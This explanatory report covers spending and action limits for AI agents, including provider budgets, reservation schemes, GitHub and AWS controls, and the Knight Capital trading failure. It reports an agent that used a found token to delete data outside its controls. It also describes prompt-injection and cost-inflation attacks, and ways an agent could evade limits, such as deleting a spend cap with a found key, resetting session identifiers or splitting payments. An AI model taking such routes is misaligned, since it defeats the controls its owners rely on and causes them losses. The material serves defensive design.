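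The error code affects what the agent does next. A 429 error often means that the client has sent too many requests in a short time. Client software commonly responds by waiting and trying again, but this does not help when the money has run out. When a customer reaches its tier's cap, Anthropic leaves out the usual instruction on how long to wait and adds a specific code, `enforced_spend_limit_reached`, so that software can tell the two situations apart. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* also warns that retrying won't restore access.

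OpenAI has changed the same kind of setting from a stop to a warning. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, welcomed a new monthly cap for projects because it rejected further requests, which made it safe to publish a demo that might go viral. Users on OpenAI's forum later complained, in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, that the organisation-level cap had become an alert without notice. In *Project limits not being respected*, a user wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits, too, only sent notifications, contrary to the documentation. A user in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* noted that OpenAI had replaced the label "set a budget" with "Alerts", which described the setting better. These are users' accounts, and the current documentation offers hard limits for both organisations and projects, but the complaints still give companies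 a reason to test a limit by setting it very low and checking that requests fail.

Both providers' organisation-wide limits cover all of a company's agents and jobs together. A company can come close to a per-agent limit by giving each agent its own project or workspace and setting a limit there. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes monthly limits for individual users, but only in the Claude Code workspace. If a company sets no limit for a workspace, only the organisation's limit applies, and a single agent can use all of it.

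Anthropic warns that a spending limit on the default workspace might not count or stop usage from Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, or from certain other products. The organisation's spending limit does cover this usage.

Both companies also set their own limits, which may be far higher than the loss a customer could accept. Anthropic caps its standard tiers at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 a month and sets no monthly cap for customers on individual terms. OpenAI's limit depends on the customer's tier, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 6 October that organisations move up a tier automatically as they buy more credit.

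These limits reset every month, so a fault that begins on the last evening of a month can use up two months' allowance overnight. This is the fixed-window problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's technical reference *Spend Limit* gives a command that lets a program with an administrator's key delete the organisation's hard limit. An agent that found such a key, as the PocketOS agent found Railway's token, could delete the limit and keep spending.

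### Late totals

A hard spending limit can take effect only as quickly as the recorded total is updated. OpenAI says that enforcement "is not instantaneous" and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit, but its guide does not specify the delay.

Suppose the limit is $100, the agent spends $20 a minute, and the total is always ten minutes behind. When the total reaches $100, it shows what the agent had spent ten minutes earlier. Since then the agent has spent another 20 × 10 = $200, so the bill is $300 when the provider starts refusing requests. In general,

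overshoot ≈ spending rate × delay.

This is the formula for an alert, except that the delay in the provider's accounts replaces the engineer's response time. In *How to set organization usage limits?*, a user on OpenAI's forum claimed that a prepaid balance could stay negative for hours before the service cut off. If that lasted three hours, an agent spending $20 a minute would overspend by $3,600.

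A company can allow for the delay by setting its limit lower. If it can accept a loss of $300 and the overshoot is at most $200, it should set the limit at $100. To work out the maximum overshoot, it needs a maximum spending rate, which it can estimate from the provider's limits on tokens per minute. The lowest standard limits that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5.5 are 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that comes to 2 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = $20 a minute.

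The real maximum is somewhat higher. Anthropic charges a reduced price for tokens read from its cache of recently processed text, but does not count them towards the input limit. The limits also work as token buckets, which allow short bursts. Because many models have their own limits, an agent that switches between two of them can use both allowances at once.

### Reserving money before the call

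Simultaneous requests can exceed a budget even if the software records each cost as soon as the call finishes. Suppose an agent has $10 left and starts two sub-agents, each of which needs to make an $8 call. Both check the balance, see $10 and go ahead. The agent has now committed $16, before the software has recorded either cost.

Reading and raising the counter in one step solved this problem for the records agent. With spending, the software doesn't know the cost until the model has finished writing, so the gap between the check and the update can last for many seconds. The solution is to reserve the most that the call could cost before sending it:

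1. The software estimates the maximum cost of the call, here $8.
2. In one indivisible step, it checks that the balance covers $8 and subtracts it, leaving $2.
3. It sends the call. A second request for $8 now sees a balance of $2, and the software refuses it.
4. When the first call returns, having cost $3, the software puts the other $5 back and the balance is $7.

The total stays within the budget as long as no call costs more than its reservation.

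Khan proposes a version of this for Rust, a programming language whose compiler checks that a program uses certain values only once. In Khan's library, the budget is such a value. Spending from it uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one, and splitting it replaces the original with parts that add up to the same amount. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it twice, for example by giving the same budget to two sub-agents. The program still enforces the cap itself by ordinary subtraction when it runs.

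Khan tested the race between sub-agents by giving three of them a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent) and having each attempt a call that cost 23 units. The first Python program checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, it allowed all three calls and spent 69 units. A second Python program reserved 31 units before each call and used a lock, which lets only one sub-agent change the balance at a time. It allowed one call and refused the other two, so it spent 23 units.

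One of those refusals was unnecessary. The first call left 37 units, enough to reserve 31 for another, but the program had already refused the second sub-agent while the first was waiting for its answer. The Rust version split the 60 units into three budgets of 20, but each call had to reserve 31, so none ran. With a budget of 100 units, each sub-agent had 33 and all three calls ran.

In another test, each program had to keep a single agent within a budget of two cents. Five existing tools let the agent exceed the budget in 30 out of 30 runs, and Khan's library never did. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen counted steps or turns, which have no fixed price. The other two tracked dollars but checked the total against the budget only after each call, so they let through the call that exceeded it.

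Khan acknowledges that the 30 runs were nearly identical, because the model's random sampling was switched off, and gives more weight to 160 runs with varied settings, in which the library never exceeded the budget or wrongly refused a call. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust library when it used the same estimates. Most of the protection therefore comes from the reservation, and the Rust compiler helps mainly when programmers forget the lock. None of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue is written in Rust.

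The estimate has to be high enough to cover the actual cost, so it can tie up money that the call doesn't spend. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly reduces this to about the actual cost but adds one to two seconds to each call. In a live trial with Rig, a Rust framework, 40 tasks shared a budget of five cents. The library allowed 22, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused 18. The remaining money would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost of the completed ones.

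An estimate that is too low lets spending exceed the limit. A Python simulation of the library overspent on two providers because it used a cruder estimate. Khan also excludes models that bill for hidden reasoning, since the setting that caps answer length may not cap the reasoning. For those models, Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls first and the library as a second safeguard.

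### Bounded Autonomy: a budget for each step

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses reservations to defend against attackers who try to make an agent waste money. An attacker who controls a web page or a tool's output can feed the agent long texts or false errors. The agent may still finish its task, so the owner sees nothing wrong until the bill arrives. The paper cites earlier work in which such an attack raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times.

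One system divides a task into fixed steps before the agent starts, and the agent cannot add any. Each step receives one allowance of tokens once the steps it depends on are complete. The system confirms completion by checking the business's own records, such as an order database, because the agent's report could be wrong. Restarting a step or changing the plan does not renew its allowance.

Every call goes through a gateway outside the model. The gateway counts the input tokens, adds a small margin and the maximum length of the model's answer, and tries to reserve the total from the allowance. If the allowance is too small, the gateway blocks the call. After the call, it charges the tokens used and returns the rest of the reservation.

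The allowance must be larger than the amount a step normally uses, because even the last call needs a full reservation. For example, if a step makes three calls that each reserve 20,000 tokens and use 6,000, it uses 18,000 tokens in total but needs an allowance of 32,000, because it has already used 12,000 when the third call reserves 20,000. Chen and colleagues estimate the allowance from records of normal tasks and add 2 per cent.

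The system also has a total limit for the task, *H*. At any moment,

*H* = tokens used + tokens reserved + tokens not yet committed.

Each reservation or refund only moves tokens between these categories, so use can't exceed *H* unless a call uses more tokens than were reserved for it. The system sets aside 10 per cent of *H* for recovery. If a step runs out of tokens or gets stuck in a loop, the system may restart it from a clean record, at most three times per task.

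Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks in areas such as airlines, retail and telecoms. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of steps but no token budgets. The strongest version of each attack gave these results with a Qwen model:

| Attack | Average tokens, without and with budgets | Tasks completed, without and with budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four added messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 and 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
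| One tool result enlarged by 512 KiB | 912,800 and about 211,000 | 3 points lower with budgets |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 and 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The system saved the most, 76.9 per cent, when a tool returned a huge text, which the agent without a budget sent to the model again with every later call. It saved only 5.1 per cent against the false errors, because the attack stopped after four of them and even an agent without a budget wasted little. With a DeepSeek model, the system saved about 74 per cent in the huge-text test.

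When nobody was attacking, the budgets had little overall effect. The agent using the Qwen model completed 76 per cent of tasks with or without them, and used 0.2 per cent more tokens with them. The DeepSeek agent completed 86 per cent with budgets and 83 per cent without. Results varied more within single areas. The Qwen agent's completion rate on retail tasks was 5 percentage points lower with budgets, a difference of about two tasks out of 39. On telecoms tasks, it used 9.1 per cent more tokens with budgets.

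The budgets interfered more with legitimate work during an attack. The added messages reduced completion from 57 to 43 per cent, although all the tasks were genuine requests. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, the agent completed 58, 64 and 55 per cent of tasks with the recovery reserve, and 21, 23 and 31 per cent without it. A hard limit that simply ended the job would have kept spending down but left most users' tasks unfinished.

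The other agent had no token budget at all, so the comparison can't show whether all this machinery is necessary or how much a single limit per task would have achieved. The measured savings are also averages, whereas the guarantee concerns the worst case, *H*, and the paper does not give values for *H*.

### Agents that pay merchants

Some agents also pay for goods and services directly. Khan describes ATXP, a payment provider that gives an agent a wallet. When the wallet is empty, a gateway rejects further requests that would draw on it, returning the web error 402, "Payment Required". The balance is a hard limit on everything the agent buys through that wallet, with no time window. If the owner puts in $300, the agent can lose about $300, whether over an hour or a year. An automatic monthly top-up would turn this into a limit of $300 a month.

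The ATXP wallet's total can also lag behind spending. Khan notes that the gateway can't stop a request already under way from exceeding the limit, because it checks the wallet and not the cost of each call.

A purchase at a fixed price is easier to control than a call to a model, because the price is known before payment. The software can reserve exactly that amount instead of several times too much. A card authorisation works this way when a shop asks the bank to set aside the price of an order before sending the goods.

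An owner can also combine a limit per payment with a limit per period. Suppose an agent buys office supplies with limits of $50 per payment and $300 a month. The limit per payment alone would allow any number of $50 purchases, and the monthly limit alone would allow a single purchase of $300. Together they allow at most six $50 payments a month.

The limit per payment also limits how much the agent can overspend when the monthly total is out of date. If the total is ten seconds behind and the agent makes one payment a second, about ten extra payments can get through, costing up to $500 on top of the $300. Without the limit per payment, each of those payments could be as large as the merchant charged. If the payment system reserves each amount against the $300 limit before it pays, a seventh payment of $50 fails however quickly the agent sends it.

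## Limits built into agent platforms by GitHub and Amazon

GitHub and Amazon have built limits into their agent platforms for actions that a spending budget does not prevent, such as closing the wrong bug reports or refunding the wrong customers. GitHub limits how many changes an agent may make in one run, while Amazon checks each call against a record of the agent's earlier calls.

### GitHub: one job proposes and another writes

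GitHub Agentic Workflows lets the owners of a repository, which holds a software project's files, give an agent routine work such as sorting bug reports. It runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts scripts when something happens in the repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that everything in an ordinary action shares the same access by default, so an agent running there could read stored passwords and contact any server.

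Agentic Workflows therefore divides each run into separate jobs:

1. The agent works in a job that can only read the repository. To post a comment, for example, it calls a tool that adds the request to a file.
2. Another job, which GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes, scans the agent's output for leaked passwords, malicious code and signs of planted instructions.
3. A job with permission to write reads the requests, checks them against the limits and carries out those that pass.

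The last job, which makes the changes the agent has requested, enforces the limits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that the job's credentials never reach the agent. According to GitHub's description of the architecture, writing starts only after the agent has finished, so the job has the complete list of requests before it changes anything.

The owner lists the kinds of write that a workflow may make and can set a maximum for each. Most kinds that the owner leaves out have a limit of zero. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives these defaults for the kinds on the list:

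| Kind of write | Default maximum per run |
|---|---|
| Open an issue (a bug report or task) | 1 |
| Post a comment | 1 |
| Propose a code change (a pull request) | 1 |
| Merge a pull request into the project | 1 |
| Add labels | 5 calls |
| Close pull requests | 10 |
| Start other workflows | 3 |
| File security alerts about the code | Unlimited |

The specification requires the system to reject any operation that breaks a limit. If an agent asks to close 40 pull requests under the default setting, the job closes no more than ten. The agent can't override this limit, but the owner can raise or remove it.

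One pull request can change many files, so GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* sets a separate default limit of 100 changed files per pull request. If a pull request exceeds that limit, GitHub refuses to create it and reports an error. In the formula N × *h*, the default N is one pull request and *h* is up to 100 changed files.

Starting other workflows is harder to limit, because each one may start more. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. After five rounds, 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 agents have been started. If each could start a maximum of one, the total would be five.

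That page gives a default maximum of one for starting workflows, whereas *Safe Outputs* gives three, so an owner should set the number explicitly. GitHub also imposes a five-second delay between the workflows that one run starts, and nobody can switch it off. The delay slows growth in the number of runs, but neither the delay nor a maximum of one stops a chain in which each workflow starts the next.

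### GitHub's limits on runs and users

A limit on each run bounds the total harm only if something also bounds the number of runs. On GitHub, the agent's part of a run stops after 20 minutes by default. An owner can also set a deadline, as a date or a number of hours, after which the workflow starts no more agents. GitHub checks the deadline before the agent starts, so a run that begins just before the deadline can presumably continue until its own time limit.

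The owner can also cap each user's runs of a workflow at one to ten per window. The window lasts one hour by default and three hours at most. If a user exceeds the cap, GitHub cancels the new run before the agent starts. According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, the window slides, so a user cannot double the allowance by waiting for a reset.

By default, however, this cap doesn't apply to users with the admin, maintain or write role. If a workflow may close ten pull requests per run and each user may start five runs an hour, an outside contributor can cause at most 50 closures an hour. For an exempt user, the main constraint is that GitHub runs one agent at a time for each AI engine, so the total depends on the agent's speed, as it does with an alert. If each run takes two minutes, an exempt user can start up to 30 runs an hour and cause up to 300 closures.

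People with these roles can already change the repository directly, so the exemption gives a malicious colleague little new power. It matters more for accidents, because a developer's faulty script could trigger the workflow in a loop and the cap would not stop it. An owner can remove the exemption by emptying the list of exempt roles. Even then, the cap applies to each user separately, so a person with ten accounts has ten times the limit.

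### Amazon: policies that use the session's history

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building and running agents. Its gateway receives an agent's calls to tools, models and other agents, and passes on only those that the customer's policies allow. AWS already offered policies written in a language called Cedar, which apply to each request without regard to earlier ones. A Cedar policy can block any refund above $100, but it can't limit how many refunds an agent makes.

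In August 2026 AWS added two features, announced together in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. Temporal policies take into account what the agent has already done in its session. Rate limits cap traffic through the gateway per second or per minute.

AWS writes temporal policies in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. Its *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the system handles a call. The request arrives with a session identifier, and the policy engine retrieves that session's history. The engine checks the request and the history against the policies, then allows or refuses the call and logs the decision. If the tool succeeds, the engine adds the action and its result to the history. The agent cannot see the policies or edit the history.

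AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that limits how often an agent may transfer money. When the agent requests a transfer, the engine counts the session's transfer requests from the last five minutes, including the current one, and refuses the current request if there are more than three.

Another rule on the same page limits the total amount transferred within five minutes. The engine adds up the transfers from the last five minutes, again including the current one, and refuses the request if the sum is $3,000 or more. If each transfer is $1,000, it allows two and refuses the third, which would bring the total to exactly $3,000. A company that wants to allow that total has to write the rule so that it refuses only sums above $3,000.

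Both rules count requests, which matters when calls overlap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of a $5,000 cap and three transfers of $2,000 sent at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has finished when the rule checks. Khan's sub-agents overspent for the same reason. Adding up requests instead causes the rule to refuse the third transfer.

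AWS lets a company run a policy in LOG_ONLY mode, which records the policy's decisions without enforcing them. This is a sensible way to count false stops before a limit takes effect. This mode is weaker than an alert, though, because nobody learns of a violation unless they read the log or set up a notification.

Automated tools can prove what a set of Cedar policies permits, but InfoQ reports that these tools do not support Dogwood's temporal conditions. This limitation matters little for a single running total, but more when a company has many rules that depend on one another.

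### Amazon's rate limits

The gateway's rate limits work separately from the session history. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that a company can group traffic by caller, tool or destination and give each group its own limit. A limit of zero blocks the group. The limits cover requests, tokens and the number of calls in progress at once.

Amazon's AgentCore gateway checks the number of requests before it forwards a call, but it cannot check token use precisely at that point. According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, it deducts an estimate of the input tokens in advance and corrects the figure after the model answers. The estimate leaves out the length of the answer, so token use can temporarily exceed the limit, as AWS's *Rate limit metrics* notes.

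The longest window for these limits is one minute, so they protect against floods of traffic better than they control total harm. Even a limit of one refund a minute allows 1,440 refunds a day, or $144,000 at $100 each.

A request goes through if the rate-limiting service fails or the gateway can't identify the request's group. This keeps customers' systems running during a fault, but it also means the limit is not hard in the sense used here. AWS warns customers not to "rely solely on rate limits as a security boundary". With temporal policies, by contrast, the engine rejects any request that no policy permits.

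### A refund agent under both kinds of rule

Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $100 at a time. A customer plants instructions in a message, and the agent asks for 500 refunds of $100. The result depends on which other rules apply:

| Rules in force | Refunds paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund | 500 | $50,000 |
| $100 per refund, and three refunds in any five minutes | 500, over nearly 14 hours | $50,000 |
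| $100 per refund, and a running total of $1,000 per session | 10 | $1,000 |
| The same running total, with a new session after every ten refunds | 500, in 50 sessions | $50,000 |

The limit per refund doesn't cap the number of refunds, and the limit on frequency only gives the shop's staff more time to notice. With the limit on the running total, the tenth refund brings the total to exactly $1,000 and the engine blocks the eleventh. If the shop copied AWS's wording and blocked totals of $1,000 or more, the engine would block the tenth refund and the loss would be $900.

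The last row shows a way around the running total. The caller supplies the session identifier, and AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms that a new session starts a new count. If the agent's own program chooses the identifier, the agent may be able to reset the total by changing the identifier after each refusal. AWS says its frequency rule is not a security control against a determined caller, and the same is true of the running total.

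The shop can have other software assign the identifier so that the agent can't choose it. This prevents deliberate resets, but each new session still gets its own allowance. If each customer conversation is a session, 50 conversations can cost $50,000 without any of them exceeding its limit.

Putting all conversations into one session would solve this in principle, but the engine handles only one authorisation at a time per session, so AWS recommends keeping sessions narrow. The engine also combines the identifier with the end user's identity, so two users with the same identifier still have separate totals. A shop that wants one total for all its refunds would do better to keep the count in the payment service or pay refunds from a prepaid balance.

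Sessions can also restart when nobody is trying to evade a limit. When an administrator adds or changes a temporal policy, AWS ends all open sessions, and their replacements begin with an empty history. Suppose an agent has refunded $900 when a manager lowers the limit on total refunds from $1,000 to $500. The agent can then refund another $500 in a new session, bringing the total to $1,400, which exceeds even the old limit. The manager should block all refunds before changing the limit.

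According to the AWS documentation, a request with no session identifier fails, but according to the AWS technical post, AWS generates an identifier and starts a new history. If the post is right, an agent could avoid the running total by leaving the identifier out of every request. A company can check which is true by sending a few such requests before it relies on the limit.

A temporal policy can look back at most 24 hours, so a $1,000 limit allows about $7,000 in a week-long session. Temporal policies also don't carry over between sessions. Rate limits partly make up for this because they can be tied to the caller's identity, which means a new session does not reset them. With a limit of ten refunds a minute, an agent that keeps opening sessions needs 50 minutes to pay out $50,000 in $100 refunds, which gives staff that long to stop it.

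### Calls and harm outside the count

Amazon's policies apply only to calls that go through the gateway. If the refund agent finds a password for the payment provider, it can send the refund directly, as the PocketOS agent sent its deletion to Railway. AWS says temporal policies also do not control requests between a gateway and an agent's runtime in a different AWS account or region. A company that passes calls through its own servers must write code to forward the token that ties each call to its session.

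GitHub's separation of jobs similarly covers only agents that run inside Agentic Workflows. A coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop with the developer's own credentials writes to the repository without going through the job that counts actions.

A count also doesn't measure harm from the content of an action. A comment that publishes a customer's address uses the same allowance as one that thanks a contributor. GitHub's specification acknowledges that an agent may produce inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. Likewise, a $100 refund to a fraudster adds the same amount to the refund agent's total as a $100 refund to a customer whose parcel was lost.

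A rule can also count the wrong thing by mistake. AWS's technical post includes a policy meant to keep an imaginary banking agent's trades below $60,000 per session. As printed, the policy adds up a cost field from the agent's requests for market prices and does not refer to the trades. The agent could look up one price and then exceed the cap through several trades, none of which would be added to the sum.

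Another weakness of the sample is that it permits trades while the total is low but does not forbid them once the total is high. AWS allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. A separate policy in the same post permits trades after a recent price check, so it could let a trade through even after the total has passed the cap. The limits in AWS's documentation mostly avoid this problem because they forbid the action above the threshold.

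We found no independent security test of either platform. The descriptions of how they work come from GitHub and AWS, and InfoQ reports AWS's announcement without testing the product. Classmethod's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* describes an outside developer's trial of the feature, but the developer did not try to bypass it. The closest evidence on how well cumulative limits work comes from a research prototype.

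### Insuring Every Action: a reserve for each action

In *Insuring Every Action*, Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026) treats an agent's actions as an insurer treats policies. Like Khan's library, the system makes a reservation before each action. It reserves against the loss the action might cause instead of the price of a call, so the limit applies to estimated harm.

The system handles each proposal in three stages:

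1. In the quote stage, it sorts the action into one of seven classes, such as reading, deleting or making a large payment. It estimates how much more the action could lose than a safe alternative, and adds a margin for error. The result is the reserve.
2. In the bind stage, it checks whether the reserve fits the remaining budget. If so, it subtracts the reserve in one indivisible step and issues a token for that action. Otherwise it substitutes the safe alternative, such as a draft refund for a person to approve.
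3. In the commit stage, a separate program carries out the action if the token is valid. The token stops working if the action, the contract or the data behind the quote has changed.

Chen's system keeps the unused part of each reservation, whereas Khan's library returned it. In Chen's system, a harmless deletion therefore uses as much of the budget as a disastrous one with the same reserve, and the agent runs out of authority sooner than its actual losses would require.

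In return, Chen derives a guarantee about losses. Suppose the reserve for each action *s* has a probability of at most α*ₛ* of failing to cover its loss. The probability that any reserve fails is then at most the sum of these limits. If they add up to 5 per cent, total losses stay within total reserves throughout the task with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If a task has 100 actions with equal limits, each limit is only 0.05 per cent.

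The weak point of Chen's system is that it has to predict the loss from an action, whereas a company can often find the most that one action can do by inspecting the tool. The paper leaves a full check of whether the reserves cover actual losses to later work. The system also classes some actions as safe enough to need no reserve, which caused problems in the tests.

Chen tried the system on refunds in a simulator with five cases, including a routine return, a refund flagged as possible fraud and a request to delete an account. The simulator charged for wrongly refused requests as well as wrong payments, so that refusing everything would not automatically look best. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's risky actions that went ahead, with more weight on the more powerful ones:

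| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Reserve budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Reserve budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

With a budget of 700, the system released slightly more authority than the fixed cap and lost about half as much. This supports cumulative limits over per-action limits, but five invented cases cannot show how large the advantage would be in a real shop. The smallest budget gave the smallest loss, even with the penalty for wrong refusals. Choosing a budget by the simulator's losses alone would therefore favour an agent that does very little, and would not help a shop decide how much authority is worth the risk.

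Another test checked whether an agent could avoid the reserve by splitting a payment. A single $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons needed no reserve because each fell below the threshold for small payments, so the agent could still give away $500. The simpler $100 refund limit has the same flaw.

Chen fixed it by adding up the payments to one customer over a period. If *E* is the total paid, the reserve is

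1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50.

For ten coupons, the reserve is 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as for the single refund. Charging for the coupons one at a time would still let seven through, worth $350, before the eighth raised the reserve to 525. The revised system therefore calculates the reserve for the whole group before paying any of them, and it blocked all ten in the test.

That works if the system receives the whole group at the start. An agent that decides on each coupon as it goes would presumably get the first seven through. The total also covers only one customer, so an agent that gives a $50 coupon to each of 500 customers pays out $25,000 without needing a reserve.

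The right budget also varied with the agent's task. Chen replayed recorded actions from agents that handled databases, shop orders and airline bookings. Releasing half of the agent's authority required a budget of 289 in the refund simulator and 6,457 in the database test, about 22 times as much. The replays of shop and airline conversations showed which actions the system would have allowed, but not how the customer or the agent would have reacted to a refusal.

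In a live test, three models worked on a real database, and the system controlled all their changes. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out old rows. Chen ran each model five times on each task under each of five settings, for a total of 150 runs.

With a budget of 500, the system prevented the full loss ($1,350 on the table task and $700 on the rows task) in all 30 runs, though one run is weaker evidence because it included a failed call to the model. This result was nearly certain in advance, because neither deletion could fit within the budget. But the runs do show that the control worked when the models tried again after a refusal, which they did between 1 and 2.4 times on average, depending on the model and the task.

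The budget of 6,500 covered the reserve of about 6,359 for deleting the table. Both GPT models deleted it in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three.

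## Knight Capital in 2012: a trading limit that nothing enforced

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected that limit to the software that sent its orders. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

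The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to have the kind of limit Knight lacked.

### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

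Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Part of this trading went through SMARS, a program that sent incoming orders to exchanges. One exchange might not have enough shares on offer to fill an order, so SMARS could divide each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. For a customer who wanted 500 shares, it might send five child orders of 100 shares each.

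The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" selected the new programme on a server with the new code, but still started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

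Knight began installing the new code on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled.

SMARS made over 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those companies. It had a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

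The trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

### The counter that stopped working

Power Peg originally had a hard limit. A counter added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order, and the code stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. For the customer who wanted 500 shares, the limit N was 500.

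In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg no longer stopped when it should, but nobody tested for this. The fault stayed hidden for seven years because no orders went through Power Peg in that time.

A limit can also fail unnoticed in a system that people use every day. If an agent is limited to 1,000 record changes an hour and normally makes 300, its work looks the same even if the limit is broken. The difference appears only when the agent attempts a 1,001st change within an hour, which is when the company needs the limit.

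Without the counter, the 212 orders led to an average of about 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares each. Another part of Knight's system correctly detected that the orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS, the program that was sending the orders.

If the counter had worked, failing to update one server would probably have cost Knight very little, because the old code would have stopped once each customer's order was full. The code might still have bought a few shares too many, because the counter included only completed trades, not child orders still on their way to an exchange, which is also why Khan's sub-agents overspent.

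### The limits on positions and prices

The unwanted shares collected in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Every surplus Power Peg trade was unmatched in this way. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which is the value of shares owned plus the value of shares sold short.

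It made sense to limit the gross position, which adds long and short positions together. At the end of the 45 minutes, Knight was exposed to price changes on $6.65 billion of shares, but a limit on the net position, which subtracts short positions from long ones, would have counted only about $350 million.

The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a hard limit of $2 million would have stopped SMARS within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7 cents per dollar of its gross position, so a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000. Even a $200 million limit for the whole firm would have taken effect after about 80 seconds and held the loss to roughly $14 million.

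These figures assume that a smaller position would have lost the same amount per dollar. A limit on positions does not strictly cap losses, because *h*, the most that one dollar of position can lose, depends on the market. A firm can lose no more than the full value of the shares it owns, but its loss on shares it has to buy back has no maximum, because their price can keep rising.

Stopping SMARS by mistake would have been expensive, since it handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses went beyond a limit. Other groups had position limits, but these did not count unfilled orders.

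Knight also barred SMARS from offering to buy a share at more than 9.5 per cent above the best price available when the parent order arrived, or to sell at more than 9.5 per cent below it. If a share was on offer at $20, the highest permitted bid was $21.90. This kind of cap protects a firm from paying an absurd price but does not limit quantity, so a million purchases at $20 would all pass.

The cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they were meant for the opening auction, which it did not cover, and had arrived before the market opened. If it had applied, it might have stopped some of the trading in the 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent.

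Knight had other checks for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that matched customers' orders inside the firm, but all of these came before SMARS. The customers' orders were correct when they passed these checks, and the fault arose afterwards. One control the SEC says was missing is a comparison of the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. A component at the exit could have blocked any child order that took the total above the size of its parent, without needing any information about Power Peg.

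### What Knight's staff saw

Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. Some customers had sent orders for pre-market trading, and the same installation error affected them. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30.

Nobody acted on the messages. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. But they named the faulty function almost an hour and a half before the losses began, and the SEC concludes that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the failure. An alert this early can work better than a hard limit, which takes effect only after some of the harmful actions have gone through.

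Once the market opened, Knight relied on PMON, a screen that showed the firm's positions after each trade. PMON could not block orders and sent no alerts about the firm's exposure. It didn't display limits either, so staff could tell that the 33 Account had exceeded its $2 million limit only if they remembered the limit. When trading was heavy, the screen fell behind and showed inaccurate figures.

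Even so, senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account as the market opened. Knight therefore used little of the 45-minute response time to detect the problem and most of it to find the cause. The 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading.

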